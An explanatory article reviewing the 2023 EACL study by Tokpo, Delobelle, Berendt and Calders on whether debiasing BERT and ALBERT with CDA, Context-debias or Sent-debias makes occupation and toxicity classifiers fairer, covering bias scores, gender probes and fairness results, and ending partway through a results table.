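# Does debiasing a language model make text classifiers fairer? The 2023 study by Tokpo, Delobelle, Berendt and Calders

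## The question and the three debiasing methods tested

A language model learns from large collections of text, and along with grammar and facts it picks up the gender stereotypes in them. Researchers have devised several methods, called debiasing, for removing these stereotypes. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, tested whether three of these methods make text classifiers built on such a model treat women and men more equally. Ewoenam Tokpo and Toon Calders worked at the University of Antwerp, Pieter Delobelle at KU Leuven, and Bettina Berendt at both KU Leuven and TU Berlin. They presented the paper in May 2023 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics.

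The debiasing methods lowered some bias scores, but much of the gender information stayed in the model, and no method on its own made the classifiers consistently fairer. Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining debiasing with other measures, such as changing the training data for the classification task.

### From web text to a hiring classifier

A language model represents each word or sentence by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, and the difference between two vectors can represent a relation between the words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied embeddings with 300 numbers per word, learned from Google News articles. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was nearly the same as the difference between those for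 "king" and "queen", and also nearly the same as the difference between those for "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

Those embeddings were static, meaning each word had the same vector in every sentence. Tokpo and colleagues used BERT and ALBERT, which produce contextual embeddings, so the vector for "nurse" varies somewhat from sentence to sentence. Such models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from general text, typically by predicting hidden words. In fine-tuning, an engineer trains it further on labelled examples of one task, such as biographies marked with each person's occupation.

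Bias can therefore occur in two places. Intrinsic bias consists of stereotyped associations in the pretrained model itself. Extrinsic bias is unequal treatment of groups in the predictions of a system built on that model. Suppose most web pages about surgeons call them "he". A model pretrained on those pages may place "surgeon" nearer to "he" than to "she", which is intrinsic bias. An employer then fine-tunes the model to identify people's occupations from their online biographies, and searches the results for candidates. If the classifier recognises male surgeons more often than female ones, it has extrinsic bias, and women may get fewer calls from recruiters. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes this harm for this kind of classifier.

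The biographies used in fine-tuning also come from the web and carry much the same stereotype, so the classifier could have learned it from them even if the pretrained model had no bias. How much debiasing the pretrained model can help therefore depends on how much of the unfairness comes from pretraining.

The "bias transfer hypothesis", named by Steed and colleagues, is the idea that stereotypes pass from a pretrained model into the behaviour of systems built on it. If they do, a less biased pretrained model should yield fairer classifiers. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, hoped to "mitigate once and have improvements carry through to any number of downstream tasks". Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, explain that the alternative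 is to mitigate bias afresh for each new task, choose a suitable fairness measure, label examples for the sensitive trait and perhaps collect demographic data about users. Many people who fine-tune models cannot do all that.

Tokpo and colleagues, who found the earlier tests of the assumption inconsistent, asked three questions:

- Do different scores for intrinsic bias respond differently to the same debiasing method?
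- Can a method hide gender bias instead of removing it?
- Do classifiers built on a debiased model become fairer?

The last question matters most, because Tokpo and colleagues consider fairness in later tasks the main purpose of removing intrinsic bias. They chose one popular method for each point where an engineer can intervene: the text before pretraining, the training procedure, and the output of the finished model.

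### Changing the text: CDA

Kaiji Lu and colleagues introduced counterfactual data augmentation, or CDA, in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). A program takes a list of word pairs, such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen, swaps each listed word in the training text for its partner, and adds the changed copy to the original. In *It's All in the Name* (2019), Rowan Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of "the woman cleaned the kitchen", to which CDA adds "the man cleaned the kitchen". Men and women then clean kitchens equally often in the enlarged text, so a model trained on it has no statistical basis for associating kitchens with women.

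Swapping every gendered word sometimes produces nonsense, so Lu and colleagues added rules to prevent this. The program leaves a gendered word alone when it refers to someone with a proper name, because Queen Elizabeth should not become King Elizabeth. It also uses grammatical information to decide whether "her" should become "his" or "him".

An engineer can do the same to the labelled data of a single task, which Tokpo and colleagues call attribute swapping and study separately. For CDA itself, they used existing models that Webster and colleagues had made using English Wikipedia. Webster and colleagues had either trained an existing model further on only the changed sentences or pretrained a model from scratch on the original and changed sentences together. The further training shifted the associations more, but it sometimes overshot and tied professions to the opposite gender.

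A drawback of CDA is this retraining, which took Webster and colleagues 36 hours for BERT on a large array of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and nine hours for the smaller ALBERT on a still larger array. CDA is also limited by its word list. In one of their tests, they counted how many of the words a model proposed for a blank differed significantly with the gender of the person in the sentence. CDA reduced this count for BERT-large from 1.0 to 0.1 per template when the sentences contained gendered nouns from the list, but only from 3.4 to 3.1 when they contained first names, which the list did not cover.

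Some of the effect does spread to names that are not on the list. In a further experiment, Webster and colleagues exchanged only names beginning with A to M and then tested names beginning with N to Z. When they drew the replacement names without regard to gender, the count for the untouched names fell from 2.5 to 2.0. The count for the names on the list fell much more, from 3.9 to 1.2.

### Gender as a direction: hard debiasing

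Context-debias and Sent-debias change the geometry of the embeddings rather than the pretraining text. Both derive from hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues designed for static embeddings. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences do not all point the same way, as they would if the words in each pair differed only in gender. This is partly because some of the words have other senses, as in "man a station" or "grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A single direction explained the majority of the variation, and they took it as the gender direction, *g*.

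The method then neutralises words that have no gender by definition, such as "receptionist", by deleting the part of each word's vector that lies along *g* and rescaling the rest to length one. It also equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", adjusting their vectors until a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured "direct bias" as how far neutral words lean along *g* on average. Neutralising those words brings this measure to zero by construction, whatever else the vectors may still contain. They knew that gender also affects the distances between neutral words. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

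*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) reports that, in three well-known static embeddings, the first component held about 48% of the variation between gendered pairs, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%. The paper uses this concentration to explain why removing one direction ends most direct bias. But about half of the variation remains after that removal. Some of it will be noise of the "grandfather a regulation" kind, but not necessarily all of it.

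### Changing the training: Context-debias

Hard debiasing can't be applied directly to a model like BERT, which has no fixed vector per word to correct. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) also point out in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* that nobody knows which of BERT-large's 340 million parameters are responsible for the bias of a given word. Their method, Context-debias, finds the right changes by training the model further.

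It needs two word lists. Attribute words state gender by definition, like "she" or "man". Stereotype words do not, but society associates them with one gender, like "nurse" or "engineer". Kaneko and Bollegala collected sentences from news commentary that contain one such word: about 11,000 for feminine words, 42,000 for masculine words and 34,000 for stereotype words. For every attribute word *a* they averaged its embeddings over all its sentences, which gives a fixed reference vector $v_i(a)$ at each layer *i* of the model. Then they trained the model to make the following quantity small:

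$$L_i = \sum_{t}\sum_{x}\sum_{a}\left(v_i(a)^\top E_i(t,x)\right)^2$$

$E_i(t,x)$ is the embedding of the stereotype word *t* in the sentence *x*. The expression in brackets is an inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. It is zero when the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). For example, if the reference vector for "she" is (1, 0) and the embedding of "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), their inner product is 0.6, and its square, 0.36, is added to the loss. Training adjusts the embedding of "nurse" until the inner product is close to zero.

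Minimising this loss alone could ruin the model, because embeddings that carry no information would satisfy it perfectly. A second term, $L_{reg}$, therefore penalises the squared distance between new and original embeddings for all words in the sentences with attribute words. The full loss is $L = \alpha L_i + \beta L_{reg}$. Kaneko and Bollegala set α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, which gives staying close to the original embeddings four times the weight of orthogonality. They chose these values using a test from SEAT, a family of scores that compare distances between embeddings. Tokpo and colleagues later used SEAT as one of their two scores, so a good SEAT result for Context-debias is weaker evidence than it looks.

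The method needs much less computation than CDA, and Kaneko and Bollegala ran it on a single consumer graphics card. But it depends on its word lists, and Tokpo and colleagues note that it may do little for words outside them. The extra training also makes some models perform much worse. On five language-understanding tasks, the average score of the base-size BERT fell only from 75.8 to 74.9, while that of the base-size ALBERT fell from 79.2 to 67.5. ALBERT's score fell about as far, to 66.7, when Kaneko and Bollegala assigned the listed words to the two roles at random. This fits their suspicion that the retraining causes the drop, rather than the loss of gender information in particular.

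### Changing the output: Sent-debias

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, stayed closer to hard debiasing and moved it from words to sentences. Sent-debias also begins with word pairs. The authors searched film reviews, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and transcripts of speech for sentences with one of the words, and made a copy of each with the partner word in its place. They ran all the sentences through the model and applied principal component analysis to the resulting embeddings. Since the sentences of a pair differ only in gender, the leading directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ should capture gender. From then on, every new sentence embedding *h* undergoes one subtraction:

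$$h_V = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle h, v_j\rangle v_j, \qquad \hat{h} = h - h_V$$

The angle brackets again denote the inner product. For example, in two dimensions with one gender direction, let *h* be (0.6, 0.8) and *v* be (1, 0). The inner product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so the part of *h* along the gender direction is $h_V$ = (0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), which is orthogonal to *v*. A sentence that leans towards the other gender, say (−0.6, 0.5), becomes (0, 0.5). Neither vector now has a component along the gender direction, but they still differ in the second number. If sentences about nurses tend to have 0.8 there and sentences about engineers 0.5, a classifier can still tell the groups apart.

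Liang and colleagues left out the equalising step because nobody can list all the sentence pairs it would have to balance. They also removed the gender component from every sentence, even those where it belongs, such as "she gave birth to me", because separating neutral sentences from gendered ones proved too hard.

Sent-debias needs no retraining, and the subtraction takes very little compute. But fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so Liang and colleagues had to re-estimate the gender directions after each round. They also warned that a debiased model can pick up new bias from the data of the next task. A more basic limitation is that the method corrects only the model's output vector and leaves the inner layers, with any associations they hold, unchanged.

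### Two models, one language, two genders

Tokpo and colleagues applied the three methods to BERT-large (2018) and ALBERT-large (2019). ALBERT reuses the same parameters in all its layers, so it has only about 18 million, a small fraction of BERT's total. Both models turn text into embeddings for other programs to use, rather than holding conversations as current chatbots do.

All the data are in English, and the authors treat gender as binary. They chose to study gender because it is intuitive to analyse and discuss and because datasets and word lists for it exist, and they give the same practical reason for treating it as binary. They ask readers to bear this in mind before applying the conclusions to non-binary people, whose representation in language they call nuanced and intricate. They also acknowledge that no list of gendered and stereotyped words can be complete. They fine-tuned each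 model on two classification tasks, predicting a person's occupation from an online biography and deciding whether an online comment is toxic.

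## What bias scores and a gender probe find inside debiased models

Before training any text classifiers, Tokpo and colleagues applied two established bias scores, SEAT and LPBS, to BERT-large and ALBERT-large with and without debiasing. Because earlier work had found that such scores often disagree, they also built a probe, a small classifier meant to predict gender from the embeddings.

### Two bias scores, SEAT and LPBS

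SEAT, the Sentence Embedding Association Test, compares embeddings by cosine similarity. This is the inner product of two vectors after rescaling both to length one, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. For a stereotype word *x*, a set *F* of feminine attribute words and a set *M* of masculine ones, the association is the difference between two average similarities:

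$$s(x)=\underset{f\in F}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(x,f)\;-\;\underset{m\in M}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(x,m)$$

Suppose "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.50 to the feminine words and 0.45 to the masculine words, so its association is the difference, 0.05. If the similarities for "engineer" are 0.42 and 0.45, its association is −0.03. SEAT averages the associations of the feminine stereotype words and those of the masculine ones, then divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of all the associations. The result is the effect size, which is zero when the averages are equal and has a maximum of about 2.

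Because of that division, the effect size can stay high even when the difference is tiny. CDA cut the difference for ALBERT-large from 0.051 to 0.006, but lowered the effect size only from 1.715 to 1.170. All the associations had weakened, but the two groups of words remained fairly well separated.

LPBS, the log probability bias score, uses the model's predictions instead. Given "_ is a doctor", BERT assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank. "He" is a common word and may get a high probability whatever the occupation, so LPBS divides by its prior probability, meaning its probability when the sentence does not reveal the occupation:

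$$ls(w,x)=\log\frac{P(w\mid x)}{P(w)}$$

For example, suppose "he" has a probability of 0.60 when "doctor" is in the sentence and 0.50 when it isn't, while "she" has 0.20 and 0.25. The logarithms of the two ratios are 0.18 and −0.22, so "doctor" shifts the model towards "he" by 0.40. Tokpo and colleagues use the absolute value of this difference, so a model that ties nurses to "he" gets the same score as one that ties them equally strongly to "she".

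They call this original form attribute-LPBS, because the model predicts the attribute word. They also tried the reverse, target-LPBS, in which the sentence contains "he" or "she" and the model predicts the stereotype word. Lower is better for all the scores below.

| Model | Debiasing | SEAT effect size | Attribute-LPBS | Target-LPBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | none | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.886 |
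| BERT-large | Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 1.180 |
| BERT-large | Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.322 |
| BERT-large | CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.351 |
| ALBERT-large | none | 1.715 | 0.870 | 0.446 |
| ALBERT-large | Context-debias | 0.244 | 1.343 | 0.346 |
| ALBERT-large | Sent-debias | 1.717 | 0.187 | 0.111 |
| ALBERT-large | CDA | 1.170 | 0.654 | 0.772 |

### Why the scores disagree

Context-debias reduces bias by far the most when measured with SEAT, but it increases bias in both models when measured with attribute-LPBS. Sent-debias does not reduce bias on SEAT, but it removes more than half of the bias measured with attribute-LPBS.

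Each method does well on the score closest to what it changes. Context-debias trains stereotype words to be orthogonal to attribute words, which brings the cosine similarities used to calculate SEAT close to zero. But this training does not directly constrain which word the model predicts for a blank. CDA targets these predictions by training the model to fill blanks in text where "he" and "she" occur equally often in the same contexts. On BERT-large, it lowered attribute-LPBS by more than two thirds but SEAT by less than one third.

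The good LPBS results for Sent-debias are the least informative. The model predicts "he" or "she" from its output vector at the blank, and Sent-debias removes from that vector the directions that distinguish the two words. The difference between their scores will then be small for almost any occupation, even though the inner layers, where the model links "doctor" with a gender, are unchanged. Tokpo and colleagues conclude that the method debiases the attribute words here rather than the stereotype words, and they criticise Steed and colleagues for combining it with attribute-LPBS.

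Target-LPBS was meant to avoid this problem, but the probability of a whole stereotype word is hard to calculate when BERT or ALBERT splits it into several pieces, as they do with many rarer words. Tokpo and colleagues therefore kept only words that form a single piece. The two variants also gave conflicting results on ALBERT-large. Context-debias raised attribute-LPBS from 0.870 to 1.343 but lowered target-LPBS from 0.446 to 0.346, while CDA did the opposite.

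The paper's wording does not always match its numbers. Tokpo and colleagues write that bias measured by SEAT is worse after Sent-debias, but the effect size is unchanged for BERT-large and only 0.002 higher for ALBERT-large. They also write that every method hides bias from some measures but not from others. CDA lowered all three scores in the table for BERT-large, so for that model the claim depends on the gender probe's results.

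Even a single score can give conflicting results. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested SEAT with nine sentences meant to add no meaning, such as "This is the _" and "The _ is a person". They drew 20 random samples of professions and checked whether the sentences ranked the samples alike. When they used one embedding for the whole sentence, the correlations were often weak and sometimes negative, even between "There is the _" and "The _ is there". Embeddings of the inserted word alone gave more consistent results, so Tokpo and colleagues used that version of SEAT. Delobelle and colleagues advise researchers to focus on fairness in actual tasks.

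### A probe trained on words that state gender

SEAT and LPBS each look for one particular kind of association. The probe is more flexible, because it learns from examples which features of an embedding indicate gender. Tokpo and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They took attribute words and stereotype words from Kaneko and Bollegala's lists and kept those that form a single piece.
2. They collected sentences containing each word. For stereotype words, they excluded sentences that also contained an attribute word, since a nearby "she" could itself put gender into the embedding of "nurse".
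3. They ran the sentences through the model and saved the embedding of the listed word.
4. They trained a linear classifier to label the embeddings of some attribute words as feminine or masculine, and tested it on other attribute words.
5. They applied this classifier to the stereotype words, which they had kept out of the training.

The fourth step checks that the probe has learned something general about gender rather than just memorised particular words. The probe labelled 94% to 100% of the unseen attribute words correctly, depending on the model. Even in a debiased model, "mother" should be recognisably feminine, so this accuracy is not a fault.

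For stereotype words, Tokpo and colleagues report two measures. Bias accuracy is how often the probe's label matches the stereotype, for example when it labels "nurse" feminine. Mean bias confidence is the average distance of the probe's output from 0.5, the neutral value, so it can range from 0 to 0.5.

| Debiasing | BERT-large accuracy | BERT-large confidence | ALBERT-large accuracy | ALBERT-large confidence |
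|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Context-debias | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Sent-debias | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| CDA | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

Sent-debias nearly eliminated the probe's confidence but hardly affected its accuracy. For example, if a probe estimates the probability that a word is feminine and outputs 0.52 for "nurse" and 0.48 for "engineer", both outputs fall on the stereotyped side of 0.5, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is only 0.02, because each output is that far from the neutral value of 0.5.

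A later classifier can amplify such a faint signal, because training can increase the weight it gives any feature of an embedding. Outputs of 0.52 and 0.48 correspond to log-odds of 0.08 and −0.08. With a weight 50 times as large, the log-odds become 4 and −4, and the outputs become about 0.98 and 0.02. Noise grows by the same factor, so the larger weight helps only if the signal is consistent, as the high accuracy after Sent-debias suggests it is. Tokpo and colleagues infer that a debiasing method can be useless for later tasks if it leaves just enough information to tell the groups apart.

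The confidence figure should be read with some caution, since it depends on the size of the probe's own weights as well as on the embeddings. Tokpo and colleagues report no confidence for attribute words such as "mother", so it may have been just as low for those. Oddly, Sent-debias changed the embeddings enough to cut confidence to a tenth or less, yet SEAT stayed almost exactly the same. They do not explain this, but they may have computed SEAT on embeddings from before the subtraction.

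### How much the probe's accuracy proves

Tokpo and colleagues treat a probe accuracy of 0.5 as ideal. That would be the chance level if the two groups of stereotype words were the same size, but the published lists contain 21 feminine words and 30 distinct masculine ones. A probe that labelled everything masculine would be right for 30 of the 51 words, or 59%. The chance level could be different again if some words occur in many more sentences than others, and the paper gives no sentence counts.

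The results for Context-debias, 0.62 and 0.63, are only slightly above 0.59, so these models can contain at most a little hidden bias of the kind this probe detects. The same is true of CDA on ALBERT-large. The results for Sent-debias, 0.76 and 0.82, are well above 0.59.

The lists have other flaws. One word, "maid", is both a feminine attribute word and a feminine stereotype word, so the probe may have seen it in training. Some of the supposed attribute words do not define gender, including "governor", "tailor" and "deer" on the masculine side. Others are close in topic to the stereotype words. The masculine attribute words include "priest", "policeman" and "congressman", and the masculine stereotype words include "clergy", "sergeant" and "chancellor". A probe could label "clergy" masculine because it has learned to recognise words about the church. Some of its accuracy may therefore reflect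 similar topics rather than gender.

To check their results with a randomisation test, Tokpo and colleagues divided the stereotype words into two random groups 100 times and compared the probe's average accuracy on these divisions with its accuracy on the real, stereotyped division. The p-values were all below 10⁻⁴⁷. They overstate the strength of the evidence, because the test uses the average of the random results, which becomes very precise with many repetitions. The p-values imply that the real accuracy was about three standard deviations from the random average for Context-debias and nearly five for Sent-debias on BERT-large.

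This is good evidence that the probe's labels follow the stereotyped division better than an arbitrary one. A probe that labelled everything masculine would score about as well on random groups of the same sizes, so one-sided guessing cannot easily explain the result. But the test cannot separate gender from shared topics or show whether a later classifier would use the information.

### What remains after removing gender directions

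The idea that debiasing can hide bias goes back to work on static embeddings. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined the embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had treated with hard debiasing. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from before debiasing and clustered all 1,000 into two groups by similarity alone. The clusters matched the original gender leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

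They then trained a classifier on 1,000 formerly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. The male-biased and female-biased groups were the same size, so chance was 50%. These were the most biased words in the vocabulary, so accuracy would probably be lower for ordinary words. Another method, which confines gender to one number in each vector during training and then drops that number, did worse, as the classifier still reached 96.5%.

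Gonen and Goldberg explain that removing the gender direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could learn to prefer one such group of words without using "he" or "she".

They trained their classifier on stereotype words, whereas Tokpo and colleagues trained theirs only on attribute words. Context-debias specifically breaks the link between the two kinds of word, so a probe trained on "mother" and "father" may fail on "nurse", even if one trained on "receptionist" would succeed. The low accuracy for Context-debias may therefore understate the remaining bias, for much the same reason that its SEAT score is so good.

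More recent studies also found that gender information extends beyond a single direction. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, researchers removed increasing numbers of principal components from static embeddings. As they removed more, the score on WEAT, the test from which SEAT derives, fell more slowly than direct bias and sometimes rose again. Each removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions and generally changed more of the words' nearest neighbours, so removing many directions damages the embeddings.

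Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, studied CLIP, a model that represents both images and text. They trained a classifier to predict gender from embeddings of face photographs, removed the direction it had used, and repeated the procedure. A new probe predicted gender correctly for 94.7% of the original embeddings, 92.9% after they removed one direction, 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten, where chance is 50%. Removing one direction can therefore achieve very little, though these numbers come from image embeddings and do not carry over to BERT.

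### Whether a classifier uses the gender it could read

The main objection to these probing results is that information can be present in an embedding without affecting a classifier's decisions. Gender is easy to read from most texts about people. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, scored how readily a probe could extract gender from embeddings of biographies. An untrained model with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the 4.12 scored by an ordinary model fine-tuned to predict occupations.

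Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, give the clearest example of a mismatch between how unfair a model is and how easily gender can be read from it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to distinguish five medical occupations in biographies, using several techniques meant to make it fairer. They measured the gap between women and men in F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Then they trained a probe to read gender from each finished classifier.

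The ordinary classifier had a gap of 2.0 points, and its probe was right 93.2% of the time. Replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones produced the lowest probe accuracy, 65.4%, but also the largest gap, 4.2 points. The classifier with the smallest gap, 1.0 point, was trained with a penalty for overconfident predictions, and its probe was right 96.0% of the time. The test set had only 1,000 biographies, and fewer than 2% of the training biographies were of male nurses, so a few biographies could have changed these gaps noticeably. Still, these results give no sign that making gender harder for a probe to detect makes a classifier fairer.

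The result was very different when Brandl and colleagues used an artificial training set in which all nurses and psychologists were women, and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. The ordinary classifier had a gap of 11.3 points and an F1 score of zero for male nurses. Neutralising the gendered words reduced the gap to 0.4 points and raised the score for male nurses to 61.5. Whether a classifier uses gender thus depends heavily on how well gender predicts the labels in its training data.

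Orgad and colleagues tested this more directly. For each occupation, they calculated the gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier correctly identified as working in it, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. The correlation was 0.76 for an ordinary classifier. It fell to 0.32 when they balanced the training data by discarding biographies until every occupation had as many women as men. When they left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a final layer on balanced data, the correlation was 0.15. The embeddings still contained all their gender information, but using it did little to help the classifier predict occupations in the balanced data.

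Orgad and colleagues undid this improvement by freezing the model they had fine-tuned on balanced data and retraining only its last layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.70, so the frozen model had kept enough gender information for the retrained layer to become biased again.

Tokpo and colleagues conclude that a probe can indicate such superficial debiasing, but its score only roughly predicted the final outcome. Gender was much less readable in a model fine-tuned on biographies without names and gendered words than in the balanced model, with probe scores of 1.70 and 3.57. After the same retraining, however, its correlation was 0.71, practically the same as the balanced model's. Across all their occupation models, the probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in this correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards.

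Fine-tuning a debiased BERT on ordinary biographies is similar to what Orgad and colleagues did when they retrained that last layer. Gender again helps the model fit the new training data, and fine-tuning normally adjusts the whole model, which gives it even more ways to recover what debiasing has hidden.

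## What happens to classifiers trained on debiased models

To find out whether debiasing persists after fine-tuning, Tokpo and colleagues trained classifiers from four versions each of BERT-large and ALBERT-large: one untreated, and one treated with each of Context-debias, Sent-debias and CDA. They trained each version on two tasks, using original, scrubbed and swapped training data for each task. They ran each of the 48 combinations on ten different splits into training and test examples and reported the averages.

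### The tasks and the changes to their data

The biographies for the occupation task come from *Bias in Bios* by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019). They collected 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations from a public archive of web pages. They removed each biography's opening sentence, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", so a classifier has to infer the occupation from the rest. Tokpo and colleagues kept the seven occupations with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men.

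The other task is to detect toxic comments, defined as those rude or disrespectful enough to make someone want to leave the discussion. The comments come from the Jigsaw dataset, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) built from 1.8 million forum comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Human raters scored all of them for toxicity and marked which groups 450,000 of them mention. The gender label therefore describes the people a comment is about, not its author. Tokpo and colleagues kept only clear cases, with a toxicity score above 0.5 or exactly 0 and a reference to only one gender, which makes the task easier than real moderation.

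Scrubbing deletes gendered words and names from the training texts. De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted only the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr". Tokpo and colleagues found this too limited, so they added the gendered words from Kaneko and Bollegala's lists as well as a long list of names. They warn that deleting words can make the training texts ungrammatical and therefore unlike the texts the classifier later processes.

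Swapping applies the CDA procedure to the task's own training texts, including any names in them. Each copy keeps the label of its original, so a nurse's biography with "he" in place of "she" is still labelled "nurse".

Neither change removes everything that differs between women's and men's biographies. After scrubbing biographies with their own, shorter word list, De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender correctly for up to 68% of them in a balanced sample, where chance is 50%. Words such as "husband" and "women" still revealed gender. The longer list covers those two, but many other words correlate weakly with gender, and De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to delete them all.

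### TPRD and CF

The true positive rate difference, TPRD, compares how often the classifier recognises women and men who really belong to a category:

$$\text{TPRD}=P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,A=a)-P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,A=a')$$

Here *y* = 1 means the label is correct for this text, *ŷ* = 1 means the classifier assigns it, and *a* and *a′* are the two genders. One of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones, a gap of 0.165. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than there really is.

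The counterfactual fairness score, CF, compares each text *x* with a copy *x′* in which the gendered words are exchanged:

$$\text{CF}=\text{mean}\,\bigl|P(\hat y=y\mid x)-P(\hat y=y\mid x')\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier gives "surgeon" a probability of 0.80 for one surgeon's biography and 0.74 for its swapped copy. For a second surgeon, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.88. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, so CF is 0.04. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such a test shows what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words. If the person had the other gender, much else in the biography might differ too, so the test does not show what the classifier would predict in that case.

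### Results for biographies

These are the results for BERT-large. Lower is better for both measures.

| Debiasing | TPRD, original data | TPRD, scrubbed | TPRD, swapped | CF, original data | CF, scrubbed | CF, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| CDA | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
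| Sent-debias | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

On the original data, debiasing the model hardly changed TPRD. Changing the data had a somewhat larger effect, and CDA combined with swapping gave the lowest TPRD, 0.116. Accuracy stayed at about 98% throughout. ALBERT-large gave similar results. Its TPRD was 0.138 without debiasing and between 0.137 and 0.145 with debiasing. Swapping alone lowered TPRD to 0.121, and CDA with swapping lowered it to 0.115.

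Swapping cut CF from 0.051 to 0.008, and Sent-debias alone cut it to 0.007 while barely changing TPRD. On ALBERT-large, Sent-debias cut CF from 0.060 to 0.007 but raised TPRD slightly.

Tokpo and colleagues suggest that Context-debias failed because its word lists are short, and the listed words may be unimportant in the task's texts or absent from them. This is plausible for the biographies, because the opening sentence, where a word like "nurse" or "engineer" is most likely to appear, was removed. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because CDA retrains the model on a much larger body of text and did no better by itself.

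Tokpo et al. note that Sent-debias is not quite an intrinsic method here, because it acts on the embedding of the whole text rather than on those of single words. The classifier's only input is that embedding. If Sent-debias removes the part that separates "he" texts from "she" texts, swapping the words can barely affect the prediction, and CF falls. Other differences between women's and men's biographies remain in the embedding, which would explain why TPRD doesn't fall as well.

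### How large the differences are

Most TPRD figures for biographies have error margins of 0.02 or 0.03, so the ranges overlap for nearly every comparison in the table. Tokpo and colleagues write that changing the data "significantly improves" fairness, but they report no significance test for these results.

The paper does not specify whether its margins are standard deviations across the ten splits. If they are, the fall from 0.135 to 0.116 for BERT-large is roughly 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two, while the corresponding fall for ALBERT-large, from 0.138 to 0.115, is more than three. A split-by-split comparison might give clearer results. Adding CDA to swapping gains only a further 0.006 for either model, far too small to distinguish from noise.

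Some of this noise comes from small groups. The smallest occupation in the full dataset, rapper, has 1,406 biographies, so a tenth of them is about 140. If one in ten of those were about a woman, one extra mistake would change the rate for women by about seven percentage points.

The large improvements in CF are well outside the margins, but they are less impressive than they look. Swapping trains the classifier on both versions of every text with the same label, which directly teaches it to treat them alike, and this is what CF measures.

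Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, show that a method can make a classifier fairer for the identity terms it covers while barely helping with others. They replaced 35 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", with one placeholder when training toxicity classifiers. For non-toxic comments, the average change in prediction when they exchanged these terms fell from 0.140 to exactly zero. For terms outside the list, it fell only from 0.091 to 0.090.

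### Results for toxic comments

On the Jigsaw data, the TPRD figures were as follows.

| Debiasing | BERT, original data | BERT, scrubbed | BERT, swapped | ALBERT, original data | ALBERT, scrubbed | ALBERT, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| Context-debias | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
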